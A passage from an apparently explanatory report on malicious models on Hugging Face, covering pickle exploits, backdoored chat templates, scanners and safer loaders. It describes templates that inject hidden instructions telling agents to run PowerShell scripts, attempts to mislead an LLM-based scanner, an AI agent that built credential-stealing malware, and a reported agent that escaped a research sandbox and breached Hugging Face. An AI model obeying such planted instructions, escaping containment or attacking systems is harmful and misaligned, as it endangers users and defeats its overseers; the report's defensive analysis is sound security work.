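Turning off `trust_remote_code` does not stop a malicious template, because the setting governs Python modules. Sandboxing the template can prevent it from reaching Python functions or files, but not from writing a misleading prompt, because the sandbox must still let the template build the prompt.

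An attacker can plant a backdoor in a template much more easily than in a model's weights because it requires no training, but a template backdoor is less dependable. The model may ignore the added instruction or mention it in an answer, and a program that uses its own template will never apply the one in the file.

A template is also much easier to inspect than millions of weights, because it is readable text. A defender can compare it with the version the model's original developer published, or replace it with that version. Printing the finished prompt for a few test conversations helps too, but it will not reveal an instruction that the template adds only when a user mentions a word missing from the tests.

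## Malicious models found on public hubs

Attackers have tried most of these methods on Hugging Face, from pickle files to chat templates. Some published reports count researchers' demonstrations as attacks, and some count every download as a victim, even though a download may have gone to an automated system or to someone who never ran the harmful part.

### The 2024 survey

Zhao and colleagues carried out the first systematic search for malicious models in 2024, when Hugging Face had less than a quarter of the models it has now. They ran their tool, MalHug, for more than three months on a copy of the hub kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company.

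MalHug extracts any code from pickle files and Keras Lambda layers without running it, then traces how data moves through that code. Code that reads a computer's settings and sends them to a website is suspicious, though reading settings or contacting a website may be innocent on its own. Separate text patterns catch shell commands that the tracing would miss. Researchers then reviewed the results by hand.

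A search of 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset loading scripts. Of the malicious models, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Lambda layers. The earliest of these uploads was from March 2022, about two years before the search.

The total includes harmless proofs of concept, which researchers upload to show that an attack works, so there were fewer than 100 real attacks. Some cases are hard to classify. One account had ten models labelled "for research use", with warnings not to download them, yet they opened reverse shells to servers in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. The loading script of the dataset `Besthpz/best` is much harder to explain as research, because it copied the passwords and cookies saved in the user's Chrome browser and sent them to a remote server.

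Simply counting risky functions would have given a far higher number. The models contained 3,775 uses of `getattr`, which Hugging Face labels unsafe, but Zhao and colleagues found none that were malicious.

### Remote control through pickle files

In January 2025, ReversingLabs reported two PyTorch models that opened a reverse shell to a fixed address. Hugging Face's scanners had not marked either as unsafe. ReversingLabs noticed them because its own scanner flagged code in their pickle files that could start new processes and open network connections. Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours of the report. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) estimated from screenshots of the repositories that the models had been up for more than eight months.

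In February, ReversingLabs reported a set of malicious models under the name nullifAI and thought they looked like tests of a new technique. The models didn't imitate any popular model. Their uploader had packed them in the 7z format, which PyTorch's normal loading function cannot open, so an ordinary user would have struggled to trigger the malicious code.

JFrog, another security company, has found similar models and is less willing to excuse them. Its researchers say genuine demonstrations usually avoid causing harm, whereas a reverse shell gives a stranger access to the user's machine. The two models were probably tests, but they were still dangerous to anyone who managed to run them.

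A smaller case from March 2026 also looks like a test, since the account behind it was called LQCTestingSpace. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), a repository posing as the language model Qwen2 had no weights, only a 10.2 KB pickle file that opened a reverse shell to a rented Amazon server in Singapore. The repository stayed up for three days and had 108 downloads. Hugging Face's scanners had either reported no issue or had not finished scanning.

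Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes files that come closer to a real campaign. Rapid7, also a security company, found four PyTorch files on one suspicious account while hunting for malicious pickle files. Two were 495 bytes long, enough for a command but not for a useful model. When loaded, they fetched a script that installed a remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker lasting control of a computer. Another file downloaded its trojan from the same Hugging Face account.

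The attacker built the trojan with VShell, a tool originally meant for authorised security tests. Suspected Chinese state-backed groups have also used VShell, but modified copies circulate widely, so its use does not identify the attacker. Hugging Face was already showing a warning on the files when Rapid7 examined them. Rapid7 does not report how many times the files were downloaded or how long they were available. Names like `ws.pth` and `kcp.pth` are unlikely to attract anyone looking for a model, so the attacker may have planned to deliver the files some other way.

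### A fake OpenAI repository

The attack with the highest download count didn't use a model file. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script by hand.

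The script printed fake training output while it fetched an infostealer, a program that collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The attack, which worked only on Windows, was almost certainly a crime rather than research. One of its download servers had also distributed malware linked to a campaign against users of npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages.

In under 18 hours the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed two automatic patterns. Fadilpašić nevertheless wrote in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the malware had reached more than 240,000 computers. The real number of infected computers is unknown and probably far smaller, because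 a victim had to download the repository to a Windows machine and run the script.

Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found that another account had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script on 24 April.

### An AI agent that leaked its own keys

On 24 November 2026, JFrog found a credential stealer that an AI agent had built and uploaded. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. A new account published the model `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, whose files contained malicious code instead of weights. The code could run through custom Python modules, two pickle files, or a chat template designed to escape its sandbox.

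Current versions of Transformers and PyTorch block all three by default, so the attack mainly threatened people and servers that had older software or looser settings.

The code collected environment variables, settings that often include passwords and keys on a server. It also took access tokens for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. It then uploaded everything to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, so anyone monitoring the network could mistake the theft for ordinary traffic to the hub.

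Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had created it and published that machine's secrets, including an OpenAI key, a database password and a task list. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the author was ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security work, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it. The leak also showed that the agent was running a phishing server, so this was probably not a harmless experiment.

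Five hours later, the same account published a second model, which had no weights and relied on custom Python code. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The code searched for settings that appear to belong to one particular system for running models.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, but only two were presented as usable models. The agent had made nine to test how a tokenizer loader handled malformed files and two to store stolen data. The storage repositories were empty, and JFrog found no sign that any real victim's machine had sent data back.

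### Trojans and hidden instructions in GGUF files

Two days later, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The uploaders advertised all five as "uncensored" or "abliterated", terms for models whose safety restrictions have been removed.

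An account called Mir2k had published two of them, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. The attacker had appended a Windows trojan to each file, after the weights. Programs such as llama.cpp never read that part, so the models worked normally. The chat template instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If the user copied that line into a terminal, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

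The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. It also targeted cryptocurrency wallets and mined Monero when the computer was idle. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) adds that antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files.

The attacker uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November but did not add the malicious instruction to the templates until 26 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*). Anyone who downloaded a file before then has the trojan on disk but not the instruction that leads the user to start it. The same account had created 12 empty repositories named after models expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B, perhaps to attract downloads later.

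The second account, timdedid, had published three identical files, which had 482 downloads in total and no trojan attached. When the user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction telling any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run the command. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

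Pillar Security demonstrated in July 2025 that a GGUF template could hide instructions, but Malspark's finds are real attacks. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, so the Mir2k models were available for about a week and contained the malicious instruction for about three days. On 29 November, Cornelißen found that Ollama, another service for downloading and running models, still offered a copy of the timdedid model, which had 173 downloads there.

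Malspark's headline describes the downloads as "2400+ victims", although Düzgün notes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Cornelißen criticises the headline and notes that nobody knows how many computers were infected. The download count reached 2,807 before the models were removed, according to 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*. Some of the last downloads may well have come from researchers who had read Malspark's report.

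### Attacks that use the hub without a malicious model

Criminals also use Hugging Face as free storage for ordinary malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware* describes a fake Android security app that downloaded its harmful component from the hub. The security company Bitdefender found the campaign, which appears to have infected the phones of thousands of people. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes how the operator of a malicious JavaScript package stored both malware and stolen data on the hub.

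At the end of November 2026, JFrog found at least 201 model repositories and 3,501 Spaces, which are pages for demonstrating models, in a campaign that offered fake cheats for computer games. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* says that some of the model repositories had spoofed pages and others were empty. Counting these repositories as malicious models would greatly overstate the danger of loading a model.

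In July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code inside Hugging Face and let an intruder steal credentials and enter several of the company's internal systems, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Elastic, a security software company, says the intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from OpenAI's research sandbox.

### How common malicious models are

*Canary*, an undated project page, reports an audit of chat templates in GGUF models. The table compares its result with those of the two large surveys.

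| Survey | What it reported on | Examined | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Code in pickle, Keras and TensorFlow models | 705,991 models | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Düzgün | Chat templates and data hidden in GGUF files | 3,273,389 repositories | 5 | 1 in 655,000 |
| *Canary* | Chat templates that change a model's behaviour | 185,000 GGUF models | 24 | 1 in 7,700 |

All three rates are low, but they can't show whether Hugging Face became safer between 2024 and 2026. Zhao and colleagues did not examine chat templates, and Malspark's result doesn't measure how many malicious pickle files were on the hub that day. Malspark's rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Dividing its five malicious models by the 572,184 chat templates it scanned gives a rate of about 1 in 114,000.

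Even then, *Canary*'s rate is about 15 times higher, although both projects looked at templates. *Canary* may use a broader definition than Malspark, since it counts any template that secretly changes what the model says, for instance by suppressing content. The two audits may also have covered different periods. Neither rate is a reliable estimate of how common malicious templates are.

These surveys would have missed several of the attacks described above. MalHug inspects model files and dataset scripts, so it would have missed the fake OpenAI repository, whose victims ran a separate script. It would also have missed the AI agent's second model, which had no weights and kept its malicious code in custom Python modules. A search limited to chat templates would have found neither.

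Hugging Face often removes malicious models quickly once someone reports them, so a scan on a single day misses most of them. If attackers uploaded one malicious model every day and each stayed up for three days, a perfect scan on any one day would find only three of the year's 365. The nullifAI models, which stayed up for months, were much easier to catch this way than the AI agent's models, which lasted less than a day.

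The average rate across the whole hub is also a poor guide to a particular user's risk. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models in July with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". If the number was similar in November, Malspark's five finds would be roughly 1 in 1,300 of these models, about 500 times the rate for the whole hub. Downloading such a model from an unknown account is much riskier than downloading a well-known model from its original developer.

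## Scanning model files before loading them

A scanner inspects a model file before anyone loads it and reports suspicious content. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files, and a company can run its own on everything its staff download. Scanners mainly target pickle files because they are dangerous and still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 of them, or 9.3%.

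### How a scanner reads a file

A scanner has to find every pickle program in a download and, without running any of them, work out what each would do and whether that is dangerous.

The altered copy of Microsoft's ResNet classifier has one extra call in pytorch_model.bin. The scanner opens this ZIP archive, finds data.pkl, and goes through the opcodes in order, listing every callable that an import opcode names. The list contains the four harmless names found in the original file, plus the name of a function that runs operating-system commands, so the scanner raises an alarm. The function doesn't run during the scan because the scanner only reads its name.

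Scanners differ in how closely they follow the program. ModelScan, a free tool from the security company Protect AI, treats the file as a string of bytes and searches it for known signs of unsafe code, according to Protect AI's *ModelScan*. It also covers Keras's HDF5 files and TensorFlow's SavedModel, where it flags operations that read or write files. Fickling executes the program symbolically on its own version of the pickle machine, according to Trail of Bits' *Fickling*. It records which function the file would call, and with what arguments, without calling it.

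A scan can also fail. ModelScan returns separate codes for a clean file, a file with problems, a scan that stopped with an error and an unsupported file type. PickleScan, a free scanner that Hugging Face also uses, has separate codes for the first three, according to its project page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*. A download script that blocks a file only when the scanner reports a problem would let through every file the scanner could not read. Users of the hub face the same problem, since 685 of the 9,544 pickle-based files in Qin and colleagues' survey had no valid scan result.

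### Denylists, allowlists and mixtures

ModelScan relies mainly on a denylist. It raises fairly few false alarms, since most harmless files use nothing on the list, but it catches only what its developers thought to forbid. Few Python functions are dangerous in themselves, but *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) points out that many ordinary library functions call a dangerous one internally, and a complete denylist would have to include them all.

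*Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (Trail of Bits, 2025) calls such a list impossible in practice. To illustrate this, the company uploaded to Hugging Face a test file that could load an attacker's model from the internet in place of the expected one. None of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it.

Fickling therefore uses an allowlist. Trail of Bits permits a callable only if it meets four conditions:

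- It cannot execute code or lead to code execution.
- It cannot read or change the attributes or items of an object.
- It cannot import other Python objects or obtain references to them.
- It cannot start another round of deserialization.

Trail of Bits built Fickling's list of allowed imports from 3,000 pickle files in the most popular repositories on Hugging Face. Most of the files used the same few imports. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the harmless ones.

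In contrast, Qin and colleagues found that Fickling flagged 99.5% of harmless files. The two tests probably measured different features of Fickling, which has a general safety check as well as the machine learning allowlist. Qin and colleagues describe a default list that permits only a few built-in types such as `set` and `bool`, which doesn't sound like a list drawn from 3,000 real models. Anyone who tries Fickling on models should check that it is using the machine learning list. The other test's 99% may still be optimistic, because its harmless files came from the same hub as the files used to build the list.

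PickleScan combines a denylist of names it treats as dangerous with an allowlist of names it treats as safe, and it leaves anything else for the user to judge. Hugging Face's labels follow this scheme. Of the 8,859 files in the survey with a scan result, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that use `getattr` to rebuild themselves.

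Liu and colleagues object that most users lack the expertise to decide whether a file marked "caution" is safe. Because a third of these files carry the label, people will probably learn to ignore it. Hugging Face warns that its import scan is not foolproof and that it maintains its lists on a best-effort basis.

All three designs classify a callable by its name, but a name like `getattr` appears in both harmless files and attacks. JFrog's scanner instead extracts the code inside a model and analyses what it does. JFrog, which sells the scanner, reports that it eliminates more than 96% of the false positives that other scanners produce on Hugging Face, and that it found 25 malicious models the others had missed (JFrog, 2025).

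### Why scanners miss attacks

Scanners miss some attacks partly because their lists of dangerous functions are incomplete. Liu and colleagues searched Python's standard library and common machine learning libraries for functions that an attacker could misuse, and found 133. The best of the four scanners they tested missed 89% of these.

Scanners also miss attacks when a framework loads pickle programs from places they do not check. Frameworks create more of these places by continuing to support outdated formats so that old files still work. Liu and colleagues identified 22 routes by which five frameworks reach a pickle program, and the scanners missed 19 of them entirely. Lengthening a scanner's denylist does not catch these attacks, because the scanner never reads the pickle program that contains the function's name.

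A scanner may find the right program to check and still crash while reading it. Cisco built a tool that generates thousands of unusual but valid pickle files per second and ran it against several scanners, including its own. Some files made the scanners crash or stop early. The developers fixed the problems in Fickling 0.1.5 and PickleScan 0.0.32. A broken pickle file can still run code, as the nullifAI files did, so a scanner should also report whatever it found before the damaged part.

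Researchers keep finding gaps of both kinds. Sonatype, a software security company, reported four flaws in PickleScan that its developers had fixed by version 0.0.23, and JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) reported three more, all critical. A clean result from an older version is weak evidence that a file is safe, so stored files are worth rescanning after each scanner update.

Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, tested 3,000 malicious models of their own against five tools. The tools missed the attack in 48.5% of the 15,000 tests, and in 63% of those using the strongest variant. ModelScan and PickleScan missed all 3,000 malicious models. Fickling flagged all of them, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models.

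ModelTracer did best, detecting 2,681 attacks with no false alarms. It loads the model and monitors the program's requests to the operating system. Loading the model runs any attack it contains, so ModelTracer is only safe to use on an isolated machine.

These attacks also required the victim to install or download extra code alongside the model, so the results are less worrying for someone who loads a single file and installs nothing else. But they show that a clean model file is little evidence that the packages its uploader asks people to install are safe.

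### DITTO: judging a call by its context

Qin and colleagues designed their scanner, DITTO, to address both causes of misses and to reduce false alarms as well.

DITTO finds pickle programs by running the framework's own loading function, such as `torch.load`, and intercepting each program just before Python would execute it. It therefore finds the same programs as the framework, provided the user has chosen the right loading function.

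DITTO then runs the program on an emulated pickle machine. The emulator handles routine opcodes normally. When an import, call or alteration involves anything outside PyTorch's allowlist, the emulator creates a placeholder instead of carrying out the operation. The placeholder records what the operation would have done and which earlier results it depended on. DITTO uses the allowlist only to choose which steps to examine, and doesn't treat a callable's absence from it as evidence of an attack.

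The full record of a large model can be millions of words long, and nearly all of it is routine. DITTO keeps only the risky steps and what they depend on, which shortens the record by 89% on average.

A language model checks what remains to determine whether each risky callable does something needed to load the model. It classified a YOLO11 file as harmless because `getattr` was fetching a standard method of the part that detects objects. In a malicious model, it identified that the file passed a string of the attacker's code to `eval`, a function that runs text as code. DITTO gives the user this reasoning and the relevant steps, which is more helpful than only a warning that the file contains `getattr`.

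Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on PickleBench, a collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. Of the malicious ones, 83 came from a collection assembled to test PickleBall, a restricted loader, and the other nine were examples built to get past existing scanners. The table includes the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2C / (2C + M + A)

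Here C is the number of malicious files caught, M the number missed and A the number of false alarms.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | F1 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

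The error rates exclude files that a scanner failed to read, which makes the older tools look more accurate than they are. ModelScan wrongly passed seven malicious files, and its 8.4% error rate implies that it scanned only 83 of the 92 malicious files. Someone who treated unread files as clean would have accepted 16 malicious files, or 17%. PickleScan's perfect record also excludes at least seven malicious files that it could not scan.

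PickleScan raises many false alarms, even on models that people use. It flagged 177 (25.1%) of 706 harmless models from the survey of popular repositories.

DITTO's weak point is its language model. DITTO raised 20 false alarms over three runs. In seven, the language model's verdict contradicted its own reasoning, and in the other 13 it had too little context and gave the cautious answer. When Qin and colleagues replaced the default model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, all demonstrations that did no real harm, such as printing a message. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no mistakes. The 0% miss rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of scanner and language model, and anyone who changes the language model should repeat the test.

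An attacker could also put text in the file that tries to persuade the language model that everything is normal. DITTO still caught the attack when Qin and colleagues tried this, but they describe the tests as preliminary, and a determined attacker could make many attempts. DITTO's default setup also sends the shortened record to an outside service, which is a concern for companies with confidential models.

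### SafePickle: learning from opcode counts

In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) replace lists of callables with a classifier trained on labelled examples. Their scanner calculates the percentage of a file's opcodes that belong to each type, and the classifier uses these percentages to predict whether the file is malicious. The percentages don't show which functions the file calls.

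Ohayon and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on 727 files from Hugging Face. They translated each file into Python code and read it, labelling 648 harmless and 79 malicious. The best version, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), caught 87.5% of the malicious test files and cleared 96.9% of the harmless ones.

Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 score of 90.01% for SafePickle, against 62.75% for the best existing scanner. The comparison is uneven because SafePickle's figure matches an average of two scores, one for malicious files and one for harmless files, while the other scanners' scores follow the usual formula. By that formula, SafePickle's two rates give an F1 of about 82%, which is still the highest on this data, but by a smaller margin.

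The random forest did much worse on data from elsewhere. When Ohayon and colleagues trained it on their own files and tested it on the PickleBall collection, it caught 93% of the malicious files but cleared only 60.8% of the harmless ones. That many false alarms would make a scanner hard to use. They report an F1 of 81.22%, although those rates imply about 59%. PickleScan scored 86.79% on the same collection.

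SafePickle caught all nine evasive files that its creators rebuilt from Liu and colleagues' work, as well as five real malware files. These samples are small, and other researchers cannot check the results directly because the code is proprietary.

### Would the results hold for new attacks?

The older scanners' false-positive rates vary enormously from one study to the next.

| Harmless files | ModelScan | PickleScan | Fickling |
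|---|---|---|---|
| 959 in PickleBench, tested by Qin and colleagues | 4.9% | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| 648 collected by Ohayon and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 14.3% |
| 255 from the PickleBall collection, tested by Ohayon and colleagues | 100% | 7.5% | 42.9% |
| 3,000 popular text models, tested by Pradhan and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |

Some of this comes from how the researchers chose their files. Pradhan and colleagues kept only models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged, and two of those scanners are closely related to ModelScan and PickleScan, so the zeros are expected. Ohayon and colleagues may have collected mostly files that already carried warnings.

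About 250 of the harmless files in PickleBench come from the PickleBall collection. Ohayon and colleagues found that ModelScan flagged every file in that collection, but in Qin and colleagues' test it flagged only about 37 harmless files in all of PickleBench. The choice of files can't fully explain this difference, so the two teams must have run the program differently or disagreed about what counts as an alarm. Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable, and a company choosing a scanner would learn more by running it on a few hundred of the models it already uses.

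PickleBench is the better of the two new benchmarks, with more harmless files and a few deliberately evasive attacks. Neither represents attacks that nobody has seen yet. Qin and colleagues already knew of the evasive techniques in PickleBench when they designed DITTO, including one they discovered themselves. Most of the other malicious files came from earlier collections, so someone had already detected them.

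The test also included only 92 malicious files. Even if they were a random sample of all attacks, a scanner that misses 3% of attacks would have about a 6% chance of catching all 92. Real attacks are not a random sample, because attackers can run the free scanners on a file before uploading it and keep changing it until it passes. There is some reason to expect DITTO to handle new attacks better than a list would, since it doesn't need to recognise the function. SafePickle depends on resemblance to past examples, so its drop on the PickleBall files is a bad sign. Ohayon and colleagues leave the question of how SafePickle handles files designed to mislead it for future work.

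### Why most alarms are false

Malicious models are so rare that even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company scans 10,000 files, of which 10 are malicious, and its scanner catches all 10. The table shows the results at the false-positive rates that Qin and colleagues measured for DITTO on PickleBench and for PickleScan on the 706 popular models.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
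|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | about 70 | 10 | 12.5% |
| 25.1% | about 2,500 | 10 | 0.4% |

If checking an alarm takes five minutes, the first scanner creates less than a day's work. The second creates about 210 hours, or more than five working weeks, and a tired reviewer could easily dismiss one of the 10 real attacks.

One malicious file in 1,000 is also a pessimistic assumption, since Zhao and colleagues found about 1 in 7,800 on Hugging Face. At that rate, about 98% of even the more accurate scanner's alarms would be false. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.01%. PickleBench is too small to show whether any scanner achieves this, because a single false alarm among its 959 harmless files is already a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

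Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company had scanned 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories by April 2025 and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. At the rate Zhao and colleagues found, that many repositories would contain about 180 malicious models. Protect AI counts a wider range of problems, and Zhao and colleagues surely missed some attacks. But even if they had missed nine out of ten, only about 3 or 4% of the flagged models would be malicious.

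An alarm is therefore a reason to look more closely at a file, but rarely proof of an attack. Often the user can skip the investigation by loading a safetensors copy of the weights, if the repository has one, and deleting the pickle file.

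## Safe file formats and restricted loaders

Scanners try to detect dangerous pickle programs but can misclassify them. Safetensors avoids this problem because its files contain no program. A restricted loader still runs the pickle program but blocks any callable that isn't on its allowlist, so it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

### How a safetensors file is laid out

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. According to the library's reference page, docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, the first eight bytes of a file give the length of the header. The header is JSON text that gives each array's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is raw numbers.

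Suppose a file holds one array called `w`, with two rows of three numbers. The header looks like this, where F32 means that each number takes 32 bits, or four bytes:

`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`

| Part of the file | Content | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Header length | The number 57 | 8 bytes |
| Header | The text above | 57 bytes |
| Data | 2 × 3 numbers at 4 bytes each | 24 bytes |
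| Whole file | | 89 bytes |

Positions are relative to the start of the data, so 0 and 24 mark the first 24 bytes after the header. Some programs add spaces to the end of the header, which makes the file slightly longer.

Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* gives an example from GPT-2, an early language model. One of its arrays has 768 four-byte numbers and runs from position 223,154,176 to 223,157,248. The difference is 3,072 bytes, which equals 768 × 4. The loader does this calculation for every array and rejects the file if the sizes don't match. The source code on docs.rs shows that it also rejects a header that isn't valid JSON or is larger than about 100 MB.

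A pickle loader looks up names in the file as Python functions, but the safetensors loader treats the names in a file's header only as labels. Naming an array after a dangerous function would therefore not make the loader run that function.

The layout also saves time because a program can read the header and then load only the arrays it needs. In *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, says files load around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor. The faster loading gives people a reason to switch even if they aren't concerned about security.

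### What the audit covered

EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Stability AI commissioned an outside audit from Trail of Bits. Kellas and colleagues refer to "independent security audits", but both of their references lead to this one audit.

Two consultants examined the Safetensors library and its Python interface over five days in March 2023. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten problems, three rated medium severity and none rated high.

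One medium-severity problem was that the loader ignored extra data after the last array. An attacker could therefore append a Keras model to a safetensors file, and two programs could open the same file as two different models. To demonstrate the technique, the auditors made their PDF report double as a ZIP archive containing four example files. The loader now rejects files with extra data at the end.

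Another medium-severity problem was in the size check. An attacker could choose array dimensions so large that their product exceeded the biggest number the computer could store and wrapped around to a small one that passed the check. The program would then crash when it tried to use the array. The library now tests for this.

The auditors also worried about programs that read safetensors files with their own code. If a header lists the same name twice, Hugging Face's library rejects the file, but other JSON readers silently keep the first or the last entry, so the same file could load different weights in different programs. Hugging Face responded by improving the format's documentation, but other programs can still accept files with duplicate names.

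Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten problems, counting those it addressed with documentation or warnings. It did not fix the tenth, which concerned empty arrays, because PyTorch produces such arrays in legitimate models.

EleutherAI said the audit found no critical flaw that led to arbitrary code execution. That is fair for the loader, but the auditors also found that a conversion script in the same project could run an attacker's code. They left the severity of this flaw undetermined because they didn't know whether Hugging Face was using the script on its servers.

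### PyTorch's weights-only loader

PyTorch's weights-only loader makes pickle files safer without changing their format. It executes the opcodes in order but checks every import against an allowlist. Qin and colleagues reproduce PyTorch 2.13.0's list, which consists mostly of number types, tensor classes and functions that rebuild tensors, plus a few basic Python types such as `OrderedDict`.

The list also includes `encode`, the function in the harmless pickle file traced earlier, so the loader would accept that file. If the first opcode instead named a function that runs operating-system commands, the loader would stop at that opcode, before calling the function.

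PyTorch introduced the loader in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6. To find out how many models it would refuse, Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories with model files only in pickle format. They could download and trace the models in 1,426 repositories. In 219 of those (15.4%), at least one model used a callable not on the allowlist. People downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in one month.

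Only 36 callables caused all these refusals, and many came from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. A user can add a callable to the allowlist, but has to decide whether it is safe.

Some libraries turn off the restricted loader. Flair, a text analysis library, does so because its models use callables outside PyTorch's list of allowed callables. One Flair model, `ner-english-fast`, which finds names of people and places in English text, has been downloaded more than a million times. Anyone who loads it with Flair's own function gets unrestricted pickle loading even on a recent version of PyTorch, though they may well assume that the safer default still applies.

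### Flaws in the loader

In April 2025, a security advisory revealed that a malicious model could run code through the weights-only loader. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. The finder noted in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that PyTorch's documentation had called this loading method safe.

PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and made the loader the default. The flaw therefore mattered most to people on older versions who knew pickle was dangerous and had turned the loader on for protection. They included the developers of vLLM, a program that runs language models on servers. The developers had turned the loader on to fix a vulnerability in vLLM, but Corgea's *CVE-2025-24357 Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0* explains that this fix did not work with the older versions.

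A second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, affected every version before 2.10.0. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), the loader let a file apply SETITEM, an opcode that sets a dictionary entry, to objects that weren't dictionaries. It also didn't check that an array's declared size matched the data in the archive. Either mistake could corrupt the program's memory, which might let an attacker run code.

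An allowlist of callables doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because the damage comes from how the loader handles permitted opcodes and data. The missing size check resembles the problem auditors found in safetensors three years earlier. The consequences were milder there because safetensors is written in Rust, which normally stops a program before it can read or write outside an array.

CISA knew of no attacks using this second flaw at the end of January 2026, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026). Updating PyTorch fixes both flaws, but many people install it through their operating system. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists vulnerable PyTorch packages in two releases of Debian, a widely used version of Linux.

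### PickleBall: an allowlist for each library

PyTorch uses the same allowlist for every model, whichever library made it. Kellas and colleagues' restricted loader, PickleBall, builds a separate policy for each library. A flair model, for example, should need only the callables that rebuild flair's objects, and flair's source code shows which ones those are.

PickleBall starts from the class of model that the user expects to load and works through the source code:

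1. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the pickle file to import and call the function that the method returns. It then examines the types of that function's arguments.
2. If the class has no such method, PickleBall permits the file to import the class. It then examines the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes.
3. It repeats this for every new class it finds until none are left.

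In the small library described earlier, tensors load through a function that reads weights from a file. Suppose the library's model class has one attribute, a tensor. PickleBall lets a model file import the model class and the reading function, but call only the reading function. Loading the class and its tensor doesn't involve a function that runs operating-system commands, so the policy doesn't allow one.

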